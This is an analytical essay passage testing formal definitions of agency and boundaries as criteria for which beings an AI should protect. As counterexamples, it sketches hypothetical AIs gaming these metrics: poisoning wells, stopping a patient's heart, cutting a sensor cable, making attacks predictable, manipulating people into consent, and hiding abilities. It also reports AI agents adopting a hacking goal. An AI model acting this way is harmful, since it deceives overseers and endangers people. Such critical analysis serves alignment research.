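The value of the information is 22.1 bits. An agent with a random target misses the food and dies in about a quarter of cases. Most of the 22.1 bits come from these deaths, because the model assigns 100 bits of entropy to being dead. Doubling that entropy would roughly double the value of the information, but the amount of information would still be 1.37 bits.

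In a second version, the agent moves away from its target. The amount is again 1.37 bits, but the value is −13.7 bits, because knowing where the food is makes this agent more likely to starve. We therefore cannot tell from the amount alone whether information helps or harms. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) make a similar point by constructing controllers that transmit exactly the same information but have opposite effects on what they control.

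### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a simulated forager on a square field, where food decays and reappears at random places. The forager moves at a constant speed and burns fuel. When food comes within 4 units, a sensor registers its direction and the forager heads that way, collecting anything within 1 unit of its path. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

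Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding a random error to the sensor, up to a fraction η of a half-turn either way. Each detection then conveys log₂(1/η) bits, which is 0 for a random direction and grows without limit as the error approaches zero. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

Foragers' lifetimes barely changed until the sensor conveyed less than about 3.6 bits per detection, then fell sharply. A forager always reaches its food if the angular error is at most arcsin(r/R), here 14.5 degrees, where r is the collecting distance and R is the sensing distance. The threshold is therefore log₂ π − log₂ arcsin(r/R) bits. It was the same at all six speeds tested and for four search strategies, including a random walk.

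However, lifetimes get slightly shorter even above the threshold, because a forager with a small error takes a longer route. The paper's formula allows a loss of about 4% at the threshold. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat information as meaningless only if removing it does not reduce viability at all, and by that standard every bit from the forager's sensor is meaningful. An AI would need to know how large a loss it may ignore, since 4% is more than three years for a person who would otherwise live to 80.

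The forager also shows how hard the measure would be for an overseer to check. One set of parameters took about 8,000 core-hours, even though the agent is little more than a moving point with a fuel supply. For people, as with Doubrovinski's replacements, simulation would be the only option.

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as determined by the system itself, unlike a utility function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the analyst chooses it, and later work supports them. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) scores the fitness of a simulated bacterium that follows chemical gradients, and *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the theory to a planet's biosphere. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) replaces survival with a drug's effectiveness. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops viability and measures how much scrambling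 changes a system's future path. This makes the measure more general but removes the only part that related to a system's good.

### Who needs information to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that a hurricane has little semantic information, because one moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air would be in much the same condition an hour later. A flame moved to another dry log would keep burning, so flames also seem to have little semantic information.

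This result depends on the starting distribution. Suppose half the logs in a pile are dry and burning, and the other half are wet and unlit. Whether a log is burning then reveals whether it is dry, which is 1 bit of information. A full scramble puts half the flames on wet logs, where they go out. If viability is the probability of being alight, it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the flame has semantic information in this case.

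The starting distribution can also exclude people. Sowinski and colleagues found that where food is abundant enough, even a forager with a completely random sensor is effectively immortal. LuValle and colleagues give a more general condition. For successful regulation to require information, the challenges must be unpredictable and need different responses, and there must be no other route to the right response. A newborn baby and a patient on a ventilator would both score low because they have another route. The baby's parents, for example, notice what it needs.

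Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers could also measure how much a system's survival depends on information about it in its environment. Their example is an artificial pancreas, which monitors a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Systems that depend on such information would include a baby, but also a well-kept houseplant and any painting in a museum with good climate control.

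An AI that met all of people's needs would have the same effect as abundant food. Their survival would no longer depend on what they knew, and they might stop qualifying for protection. A rule against lowering anyone's score would therefore forbid much ordinary help. Having the AI maximize the value of information would be worse, because that value is highest when ignorance is fatal, and the AI could raise it by hiding food and poisoning some of the wells.

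The time horizon matters too. In the five-place model, nobody can starve before the fifth step, so a horizon of four steps would miss every death. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a horizon between 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years. Over a much longer period, everyone dies with or without the information, so none of it would count as helping them persist.

They propose searching for the horizon, starting distribution and boundary that give the highest score, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose them. But under their viability function, the value of information for two unconnected people is the sum of their separate values. The pair would therefore score higher than either person, and the search would merge them, as the procedure in the 2014 preprint by Krakauer and colleagues does. The search could also favour an ant colony over its members. A worker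 ant that dies fighting an intruder uses its information in a way that lowers its own viability but raises the colony's.

### Kolmogorov Theory

Giulio Ruffini's research programme, Kolmogorov Theory, also bases agency on persistence, but it uses the length of the shortest program instead of entropy. *Pattern, Persist* (Ruffini and Castaldo, 2026), an essay with an AI co-author, describes an agent as a pattern that keeps itself in existence using a model of the world, an objective and a way of planning. Bacteria, brains and companies all qualify. The essay holds that even a hurricane and a thermostat have models, and that they differ from a cell only in how much the models cover, how much the models can change and how long the changes last. Excluding a flame would therefore require a threshold, which the essay does not give.

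Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Weltanschauung* that protons and diamonds also persist, and reserves "life" for patterns that interact readily with the world. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) adds that a pattern is an agent only if whatever regulates it is inside the pattern. By this criterion, a painting preserved by a museum is not an agent, and a patient on a ventilator may not be one either.

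The claim that persistence requires a model rests on a theorem in Ruffini (2025), *The Algorithmic Regulator*. A regulator, R, acts on a world, W, which produces a record, x. The regulator's success is

Δ = K(x without R) − K(x with R).

A working thermostat keeps a room's temperature in a narrow, regular band, so the temperature record has a shorter description than it would with the heating off. Let Δ be the difference in length, in bits, and let M(W:R) be the algorithmic information shared by the world W (the room) and the regulator R (the thermostat). If short programs are more probable than long ones, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ), where C is a constant. Ruffini infers that a regulator with a large Δ almost certainly shares about Δ bits with its world, and in that sense contains a model of it.

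The inference fails because the theorem limits the probability of each pair separately, and there can be a huge number of pairs. For example, a machine might print a particular random string of N bits unless someone presses its off switch, which makes it print N zeros. A regulator that only presses the switch achieves a Δ of almost N bits but contains no information about the string. Any one such machine is very improbable, but there are about 2^N of them, and together they explain a record of zeros well.

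Switching something off is therefore an easy way to regulate it. If an AI had to make the readout of a patient's heart monitor as compressible as possible, it would do best if the patient's heart stopped, because a flat line is the most compressible readout.

### Does Goodhart's law move?

Ruffini and Castaldo propose that designers approach alignment by shaping the environment that selects agents, rather than by searching for the right objective. They reason from evolution, where nobody specified the creatures' goals, and those alive today descend from creatures whose goals let them persist. In the environment they propose, agents with different objectives would together sustain a larger pattern, as predators and prey do. Ruffini and Castaldo write that Goodhart's law would still apply, but that it "moves from objective design into model misspecification", which they consider arguably more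 tractable.

The essay gives no argument for this, but it is plausible in some cases. A fishing company that wants to stay in business may maximize this year's catch and destroy the stock it depends on. Its objective is fine, and a better model of the fish population would correct its behaviour. Errors in a model are easier to find than bad objectives because they lead to false predictions.

In other cases the problem remains even though the model is accurate. People like sweet things because sweetness used to be a good sign of calories, and they drink diet cola knowing it has no calories. Ruffini and Castaldo call an evolved objective a proxy for persistence, so their theory allows for a gap between the two. A better model can even make an objective easier to game. An AI scored on how compressible a room's temperature record is could raise its score by cutting the cable to the sensor, but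 only if it understood the wiring.

Designing the environment also requires an objective, because someone must decide what the environment selects for. If companies keep the AI systems that appear to work well, they also select for systems that hide faults. Someone must also choose the larger pattern to preserve. Foxes and rabbits can persist together for thousands of years while foxes eat individual rabbits every day. Ruffini and Castaldo suggest that the biosphere may be an agent, but it lasted for billions of years without humans and could do so again. They say that the pattern should include "us and our machines". Persistence does not require this, so designers would have to specify it as a value, and they could specify it badly.

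Therefore, only part of Goodhart's problem becomes a problem of errors in the model. Even that part may be hard to fix in the most important case, because an AI with a false belief about what humanity needs to survive might discover its mistake only after humanity had died out.

### Survival at any price

No choice of viability function makes survival equivalent to a good life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that if low entropy is the measure, a human could turn into a rhinoceros without losing viability, since both have low entropy. A frozen corpse has low entropy too. Distance from thermal equilibrium is an alternative, but it is undefined for many systems that exchange energy with their surroundings. The probability of being in a living state avoids both problems, but someone has to list the living states. Expected lifetime also requires a definition of death.

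A prisoner who spends ninety years in constant pain scores higher on either of the last two measures than a happy mountaineer who dies at forty. An analyst could remove states of agony from the list of living states, but the list would then depend on the moral judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend viability as a minimum requirement for nearly every goal, since an agent usually has to exist to achieve anything. This is a good reason to care about survival, but not to put it above everything else. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that agency is not essentially a drive to preserve oneself at all costs, at least if "self" is defined narrowly. A parent may run into a burning house because a child is inside, and a dying patient may refuse treatment after learning what it involves. Their knowledge shortens their lives, so its value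 on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure is negative, as it is for the agent that walks away from its food. An AI forbidden to let anyone's viability fall would have to hold the parent back and treat the patient by force.

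## Boundaries: protecting the line between inside and outside

An AI that had to respect people's boundaries could let a parent run into a fire and let a patient refuse treatment. This rule protects the line between a person and the rest of the world, without setting any requirement for how long the person lives. Its supporters hope that this line is easier to define than welfare. They usually start from the Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent once their values are known. In symbols, B is a blanket if I(inside; outside | B) = 0.

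### A graph of a knee

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the example of a doctor testing a patient's knee reflex:

- doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → leg movement
- patient's intention → motor command from the brain → spinal neurons
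- a kick from someone else → leg movement

A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and its children's other parents. The blanket of the motor command is therefore the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer. The hammer is included because, once an observer knows that the neurons fired, learning of a hammer blow makes a motor command less likely. For example, if a hammer blow and a command each have a 50% chance of occurring, and either one makes the neurons fire, they share no information at first. They share 0.19 bits once the observer knows whether the neurons fired.

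This Markov blanket is a poor guide to where the patient ends, since it includes the hammer in the doctor's hand. Starting from the spinal neurons gives a different blanket (the hammer, the motor command, the leg movement and the kick), because the method finds the boundary of whatever the analyst has already chosen as the inside.

### Friston's theory of living things

The neuroscientist Karl Friston turned this statistical tool into a theory of how living things stay distinct from their surroundings. His free energy principle sorts the variables of the world into internal, external, sensory and active states. Internal and external states influence each other only through the sensory and active ones, which in a cell would be states of the membrane. Friston claims that if such a system settles into a steady state, its internal states behave as though they were working out what is going on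 outside. The quantity they appear to minimize is variational free energy:

F = −log p(b) + D_KL[q(y) ‖ p(y|b)]

Here b is the state of the blanket, y is the state of the outside, and q is the guess about y that the internal states encode. The first term grows as b becomes more unusual for the system. The second measures how far q is from the correct probabilities of y given b.

In an often-cited 2013 simulation, Friston modelled a "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel one another in a thick fluid until they form a blob. He listed which particles affected which electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected as the inside. He then identified the other particles that affected those eight, were affected by them, or affected a particle that they also affected. These surrounded the inner eight like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because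 the forces worked only at short range. They add that Friston gave no reason for leaving the simulation's Newtonian forces out of the list.

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that Friston's papers use two definitions of the blanket, and proves that neither implies the other. One requires that the inside and the outside have no direct influence on each other. The other requires that they be independent at any given moment once the blanket's state at that moment is known.

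Two toy systems show why. In the first, the boundary takes a new random bit at every step, and the inside and outside both copy its previous value. The inside and outside never influence each other directly, but they always match, and the boundary's current value doesn't help predict theirs. They therefore share 1 bit of information even when the boundary's current value is known. In the second system, there is no boundary. The outside takes a new random bit at every step, and the inside copies the previous one. The outside completely determines the inside's next value, but the two are independent at any single moment.

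Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to the lemma meant to show that internal states perform inference. Later versions of the theory add a condition that rules out certain circular flows between the groups of states. This condition stops sensory states from directly influencing internal ones and active states from directly influencing external ones, so the names "sensory" and "active" lose their meaning. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of these points are correct but none defeats the principle.

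*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) tests the theory on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, in which all influences are weak and linear. A system whose senses and actions stand between inside and outside usually had no Markov blanket. Blankets appeared only in a narrow range of cases, where agent and environment influenced each other symmetrically, as living things and their surroundings rarely do. Aguilera and colleagues also object that the theory describes the average of many possible paths, which can differ sharply from the path a system takes. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

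In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts most of these derivations but does not consider them fatal to the principle. He concedes that the version Aguilera and colleagues tested is unsuitable for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a version about whole paths, instead of momentary states, will hold much more widely.

An AI's designers could ignore much of this dispute, because protecting a person does not require knowing whether the person's cells perform inference. But they need blankets to exist around people and not around everything else. If Aguilera and colleagues are right about living systems, many people may have no exact blanket. According to a comment under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of writing on the subject, Sakthivadivel has shown that boundaries are ubiquitous in complex systems. That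 would answer the objection, but designers could not then use blankets to decide whom to protect.

### Blankets around everything

Bruineberg and colleagues object more generally that a blanket belongs to the analyst's model and need not correspond to anything in the world. The knee graph has an arrow from the hammer to the spinal neurons, but the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the neurons. Adding these steps to the graph moves the blanket closer to the neurons, and there is always a nearer cause to add, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Treating the blanket as a physical boundary requires philosophical assumptions beyond the mathematics.

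Blankets also exist in things that nobody calls individuals. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a worked example in which a Watt governor, the mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed, qualifies as performing inference about its engine. Half a cell can have a blanket, just as a whole cell can, and the blankets nest inside each other from cells outwards. The ant and the colony would both have one. Every bit on the frozen random disk would also have one, trivially, because the bits are independent of each other without conditioning on anything.

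Like the formulas of Krakauer and colleagues, a blanket made of fixed variables has trouble following a living thing that moves and exchanges matter with its surroundings. An oxygen molecule, for example, moves from outside to inside when it passes from the air into someone's blood. Readers of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), an explanation of the idea for AI safety, discussed this problem using the example of a jumping grasshopper. The alignment researcher Abram Demski had argued that Markov blankets could not define the boundaries of agents, but he later withdrew the claim. One reader suggested that a blanket need not be a fixed set of variables, so it might be able to follow a moving thing, but admitted they had no full answer.

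The post acknowledges that real boundaries leak, since viruses get in against people's wishes and brain waves spread into the surroundings. It argues that an approximate blanket may be enough because people actively try to reduce such leaks.

### Critch's formulas

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, builds the approximation into the definition. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, divides the complete state of the world at time t into four parts:

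- the viscera, V, which are the inside of the living system
- the active boundary, A, which the viscera mainly control, such as hands and voice
- the passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls, such as eyes and ears
- the environment, E

Two quantities measure how much gets past the boundary:

Infil = Agg_t I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

Exfil = Agg_t I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

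Agg combines the values for all time steps, for example by taking the average or maximum. Infiltration is the number of bits that knowing the environment adds to a forecast of a person's next thoughts and actions, when the forecaster already knows the person's present state, including their senses. Exfiltration is the number of bits that knowing the person's inner state adds to a forecast of the environment, when the forecaster already knows what the person is doing. If both are zero, all influence enters through the senses and leaves through actions.

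Infiltration closely resembles environmental determination, I(S′;E|S), in the theory of Krakauer and colleagues, but it leaves out the next state of the senses, so light reaching the eye does not count as a breach. In the two toy systems, infiltration is correctly 0 when the inside copies the boundary and 1 bit when it copies the outside directly.

Critch requires a living system to have a decision rule as well as a boundary. The rule takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A, and the system's decisions must keep both the rule and the boundary in existence. Such a rule can predict the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch prefers this definition to Friston's account because many organisms settle for a good enough result rather than minimizing anything. But the definition accepts almost any rule, so it is unclear what excludes a rock. Sunlight warms a rock's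 surface, the surface warms its interior, and the rule "stay solid" describes its next state very well.

The division between the active and passive parts of a boundary is also uncertain. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on similar problems, expects some parts to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggests using the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing credit among contributors, to assign each part to whichever side controls it more.

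### A constraint that doesn't require caring

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, has proposed making boundaries a safety condition for very powerful AI. According to the compilation, his plan keeps the AI in a box and uses it only to produce plans for limited tasks over limited periods. A plan may leave the box only if a check against a mathematical model of the world verifies that it meets certain safety criteria, including that it does not violate humans' natural boundaries. Dalrymple emphasizes that the AI never has to value humans as ends in themselves.

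The plan relies on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that there is a set of features of possible futures that humans can understand and that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and that doing so makes human survival very likely. Boundary violations are his main candidate for these features. He calls "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his favourite goal because it is less ambitious than "human values" and less unnatural than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction.

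Dalrymple accepts that the rule omits a great deal. He expects it could not save people from cancer, which happens inside the blanket, but could save them from violence and pandemics. That limit is reasonable if the purpose is to avoid extinction. However, an AI that only *respects* boundaries, by keeping out of people's bodies itself, may stand by during a murder or a pandemic. To *defend* boundaries, it needs permission to act against whoever or whatever crosses them.

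Someone must also tell the AI whose boundaries matter. The formulas don't measure sentience, so Dalrymple's "sentient beings" have to be identified some other way. *Formalizing «Boundaries»* suggests that the AI could find these beings' Markov blankets by causal discovery, a way of learning from data what influences what, but this also assumes that someone has already specified the beings.

### An AI, a person and a door

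Suppose a person is in a room with one door, and an AI controls everything outside the person's body. Before each act, the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between two options, so its choice contains 1 bit. The table gives infiltration and exfiltration at the step where the act takes effect, assuming that nothing else varies.

| What happens | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| The AI says "open the door" or "stay", and the person always obeys | 0 | 0 |
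| The AI releases a poison gas or does not; the gas goes unsensed from the air into the body | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with the lining of the lungs counted as passive boundary | 0 | 0 |
| The AI releases the gas without tossing a coin, and was certain to do so | 0 | 0 |
| The AI scans the person's brain to learn which of two equally likely choices they will make | 0 | 1 |
| The AI locks the door and either delivers food or does not | 0 | 0 |

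Speech scores 0 because it reaches the ears first, and by the time it affects the person's thoughts, the state of the ears already accounts for it. Poison gas also scores 0 if the passive boundary includes the lungs, which is a reasonable choice because air meets the body there. If the time steps are short enough, nearly everything that enters a person, even a bullet, is in the boundary at one step and inside at the next, so it scores 0 too. If the steps are long enough, ordinary speech goes from the AI to the person's brain within a single step and counts as a violation. Critch mentions that the length of the steps could be a parameter but does not think it crucial, although in this example it determines whether murder is a violation.

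The poison gas that was certain to arrive scores 0 for infiltration because mutual information measures variation. If the gas is present in every history the analyst considers possible, knowing about it doesn't improve the forecast. An AI could therefore lower its measured infiltration by making its attacks predictable. To close this loophole, the analyst would have to compare what happens when the AI acts with what would have happened otherwise, which requires interventions as well as a record of events.

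Setting a threshold would not help much either. A rule for real people must tolerate a little infiltration because some always occurs, but the number of bits does not measure how much harm it does. The choice of whether to release a lethal gas conveys at most 1 bit, while harmless changes in the heat that reaches tissue under the skin could convey far more.

The constraint permits the case in the last row. Food enters through the mouth, so withholding it does not bypass the boundary, and the locked door is part of the environment. The prisoner can still push the handle, and neither formula measures whether that opens the door. The result changes if the walls of the room are part of the person's boundary. Critch's examples of boundaries include a fence around a family's yard, so an AI that forced or blocked the door of someone's home might violate the home's boundary without violating the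 body's.

The poisoning violates Critch's requirement that the decision rule survive, because a corpse no longer follows the rule that described the living person. But starvation and cancer violate it equally. An AI that had to keep everyone's decision rule going would be back to protecting survival, and would again have to hold the parent back from the fire. If the AI only has to limit infiltration, it can leave the parent alone, but it can also let the prisoner starve.

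### Consent and persuasion

Critch explains consent with two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex's actions leave Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, then something has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. When a reader of the compilation raised surgery as a counterexample to any rule against crossing boundaries, the compiler similarly answered that surgery does not violate a patient who consents.

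A conscious adult can open their own boundary, but an unconscious patient or an infant who needs an operation cannot. The surgeon would need a rule about what they would agree to, and the formulas do not contain one. A reader of Critch's post asks how a boundary forms as a baby grows inside its mother, and how it fades over several years as a dying person loses the ability to act. A constraint that weakened along with the boundary would offer the least protection to the people who depend most on others.

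Persuasion is a greater danger because it can produce consent. An AI that understood someone's decision rule well enough could search for the sentence that leads them to open the door, sign the form or accept a brain implant. The rule would operate normally, and infiltration would be zero. Critch clearly does not intend this, and writes in a later post, quoted in the compilation, that an AI violates a person's boundary if it interferes with their perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminishes their autonomy. But all speech alters perceptions, so this criterion relies on "autonomy" to separate advice from manipulation, and there is no formula for autonomy.

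One reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries»* doubts that it helps much to know that an attacker can only enter through the senses. The reader writes that if a superintelligent environment does not filter its messages for safety, the only responsible course might be "to go completely blind for a very long time". An AI told to minimize infiltration and outside influence might reach the same conclusion and seal people in dark, silent rooms. Another reader, replying to Critch, compares boundaries to cars that people find so useful that they never get out.

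### Starvation through inaction

The discussion under the compilation includes a version of the locked room on the scale of a civilization. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, although the AI never touched anyone. The compiler replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and therefore a violation.

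That reply covers an AI that made a promise, but not one that offered cheap services until nobody knew how to grow food. It also adds a theory of property and contracts to what was supposed to be a measurement of information. A designer could forbid the AI to make people dependent on it, but almost every useful technology makes people somewhat dependent.

The same discussion includes the example of killing Hitler in 1940. The compiler wonders whether the AI should minimize the total number of boundary violations, then backs away from the idea because it is close to utilitarianism. This is a problem for Dalrymple's "defend" because an AI that may cross one boundary to prevent several other crossings needs to know how bad each crossing is, which a count of bits does not measure.

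### Whose boundary wins

On Critch's account, cells, people, families and states all have boundaries, and protecting one can mean violating another. A surgeon who removes an appendix cuts through thousands of cell membranes to save one person. Antibiotics destroy bacteria, which have membranes of their own, and a quarantine protects a population by confining some of its members. Critch wants AI to respect the boundary of humanity as a whole as well as those of individual people, but does not say which should prevail when they conflict. Always favouring the larger system would make individual people expendable, and always favouring the smaller one would rule out surgery.

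Critch does offer a reason to expect some agreement. Parties with very different preferences can all understand mutual information and causation, so colonies of many kinds of living systems may tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. Critch calls this speculation but suspects there is a theorem to prove. Even if there is, such a norm might hold only among parties that gain something from cooperating. Humans, for example, understand bacterial membranes very well but have no norm against breaking them.

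The compilation announced a workshop on boundaries in December 2023, but the workshop does not seem to have led to a published rule for nested boundaries, persuasion or starvation. Posts from December 2025 and March 2026, on discovering agents and defining their goals, still link to Critch's 2022 definition, which contains no such rule. Doubrovinski's autonomy condition, from November 2026, relies on interventions, so it could detect even an attack certain to happen. Under the parity rule, however, it could not distinguish a pattern from empty space.

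## Goal-directedness: finding agents by what explains their behaviour

Critch's definition of a living system seems to fit a sunlit rock almost as well as a person, so an AI that relied on it would still need a way to tell them apart. People, unlike rocks, do things for reasons. If a man walks to the kitchen, opens the fridge and takes out a sandwich, an observer who supposes he is hungry can predict each step. Supposing a rock wants something adds nothing to what physics predicts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals the intentional stance, and argues that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it.

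Researchers who turn this idea into formulas mostly want to detect dangerous goals in AI systems. Levine notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If an AI used these formulas to decide whom to protect, it would treat a high score as a reason to protect a system rather than to suspect it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a planner that usually picks the best action for reaching it. They average over all the devices they consider to get the probability that a device would have behaved as the system did, then do the same for agents. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

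P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "when it's cold, heat" takes about as long to state as "keep the room at the set temperature". The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

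In their experiments, a triangle moves around a small maze with four balloons. Devices can respond only to their last move and the cell in front of them, and agents can have only four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows the published results converted to odds.

| Path | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent, about 940 to 1 |
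| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent, almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | device, about 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if agents must keep one goal | device, about a trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if agents may switch goals | agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is harder to reach. More worryingly, the last two rows describe the same path, which was classified as almost certainly a device when agents could not change goals and almost certainly an agent when they could. A path that followed the walls was also classified as a device, but "stay near a wall" was not among the four goals.

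Considering every possible description does not solve this. If the devices include all computable rules, one of them is a general planner that accepts any goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. The same is true of describing a device as an agent, since "do whatever this device does" is a possible goal. The odds therefore have an upper limit that depends on the programming language. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time, but they warn that everything might then look like an agent, because agents' planning carries no such penalty. They would therefore penalise agents too, for example by doubling the number of bits counted for each goal.

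### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose which variables are the mouse's decisions and which outcomes it might care about.
2. Choose a goal, U, that gives each outcome a value.
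3. Predict how agents at every level of competence would pursue U. The predicted probability of an action, π_β(action), is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value the action leads to on average and β is competence. With β = 0 the agent acts at random, and with a very large β it nearly always takes the best action.
4. Find the β that predicts the real behaviour best, and measure the improvement over guessing.

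The result is maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

MEG = max_β E[ Σ ( log₂ π_β(action) + log₂ n ) ],

where n is the number of options at each decision and the sum runs over all decisions. The name comes from step 3, which uses the most random behaviour that achieves a given average value, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. The score cannot exceed the sum of log₂ n over all decisions, and it is 0 if the system's actions have no effect on the outcome.

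MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if someone can affect an outcome only through some intermediate thing, they appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the outcome. For example, a woman who can visit her mother only by buying a train ticket appears to want the ticket at least as much as the visit. An AI that served whichever goal scored highest might therefore aim to supply her with tickets rather than to help her visit her mother.

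### A thermostat, a sleeper and a chess program

Suppose a thermostat decides once a minute whether to heat a room, and heating is the right choice half the time. Over an eight-hour night, it makes 480 two-way decisions. If it never makes a mistake, it scores 480 bits, the maximum.

Suppose a person controls the heater instead of the thermostat. The switch is beside the bed, but the person sleeps all night with the heater off. Leaving it off is the right choice half the time, which is no better than chance, so the person's score for keeping the room comfortable is 0.

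A chess program that plays eight games in one night, with 40 moves a game and 30 options a move, can score up to 8 × 40 × log₂ 30, or about 1,570 bits. It reaches this limit if every position has a single best move and the program always finds it. If it plays one game a second all night, the limit rises to more than five million bits.

On this account, the AI should protect the chess program first, then the thermostat, and the person not at all. The ranking is also easy to overturn. MacDermott and colleagues let the analyst search all goals about a chosen variable, here the room's temperature, and keep the highest-scoring one. One of these goals is "make the room as cold as possible", which perfectly predicts the behaviour of a person who sleeps and never turns on the heater. The person then ties with the thermostat at 480 bits. A brick resting on the switch also scores 480 bits if the analyst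 treats the switch's position as the brick's decision.

The sleeper would get a fairly good score for staying alive if we instead counted each breath as a decision and blood oxygen as the outcome. But choosing those variables requires knowing in advance that the sleeper is worth scoring and that breathing matters.

### How to change the score

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a windy grid where a simulated agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best strategy scored 37.8. Extending the goal to three squares cut the score to 16.8, because more strategies did well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. When they searched over all goals instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares, which a narrower goal explained well.

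An AI that may not lower people's scores for the goals they actually have would therefore have to avoid making those goals easier to achieve. The value of information has the same problem, because it disappears where food is abundant. Putting a goal out of reach also lowers the score. A prisoner who can do nothing to get home scores 0 for wanting to go home, so an AI could disqualify people from protection by locking them up.

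An AI that tried to maximise people's MEG would favour single-mindedness, because someone who is undecided or likes variety is harder to predict than an obsessive who never hesitates. The score is a sum over decisions, so the AI could also raise it by giving people thousands of tiny tasks with one right answer each.

Newborn babies, whose movements fit few goals well, would score far below capable software on measures of goal-directedness. Levine reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that they got this goal from another AI agent. The measures detect this kind of persistent behaviour, so an AI that protected high scorers might have shielded the attackers.

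Software can also adjust its score at will. In the windy grid, agents that made a tenth of their moves at random scored 26.1 in the search over all goals, while those that made half of their moves at random scored 2.9. A program could act at random more often to pass as a mere device, or pursue a pointless goal very efficiently to gain protection.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that separates willingness from ability. The method first tests what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best that a system of that ability could achieve. This would be fairer to infants, but a program could hide some of its abilities in the first test and then appear to be trying its hardest.

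### Which goal, and whose?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score reflects only how well someone's chosen model fits the system. A tennis player who wins 6–0 may have wanted to win, or to win by a wide margin. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or any piece, now or later. Experiments could separate some of these goals, but finer distinctions would always remain.

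They also add a second mouse to the maze. If each mouse watches where the other goes, the best move for either depends on the other's strategy. MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams cannot contain such loops. Game theory can handle them, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation, because people spend most of their lives among others who react to them.

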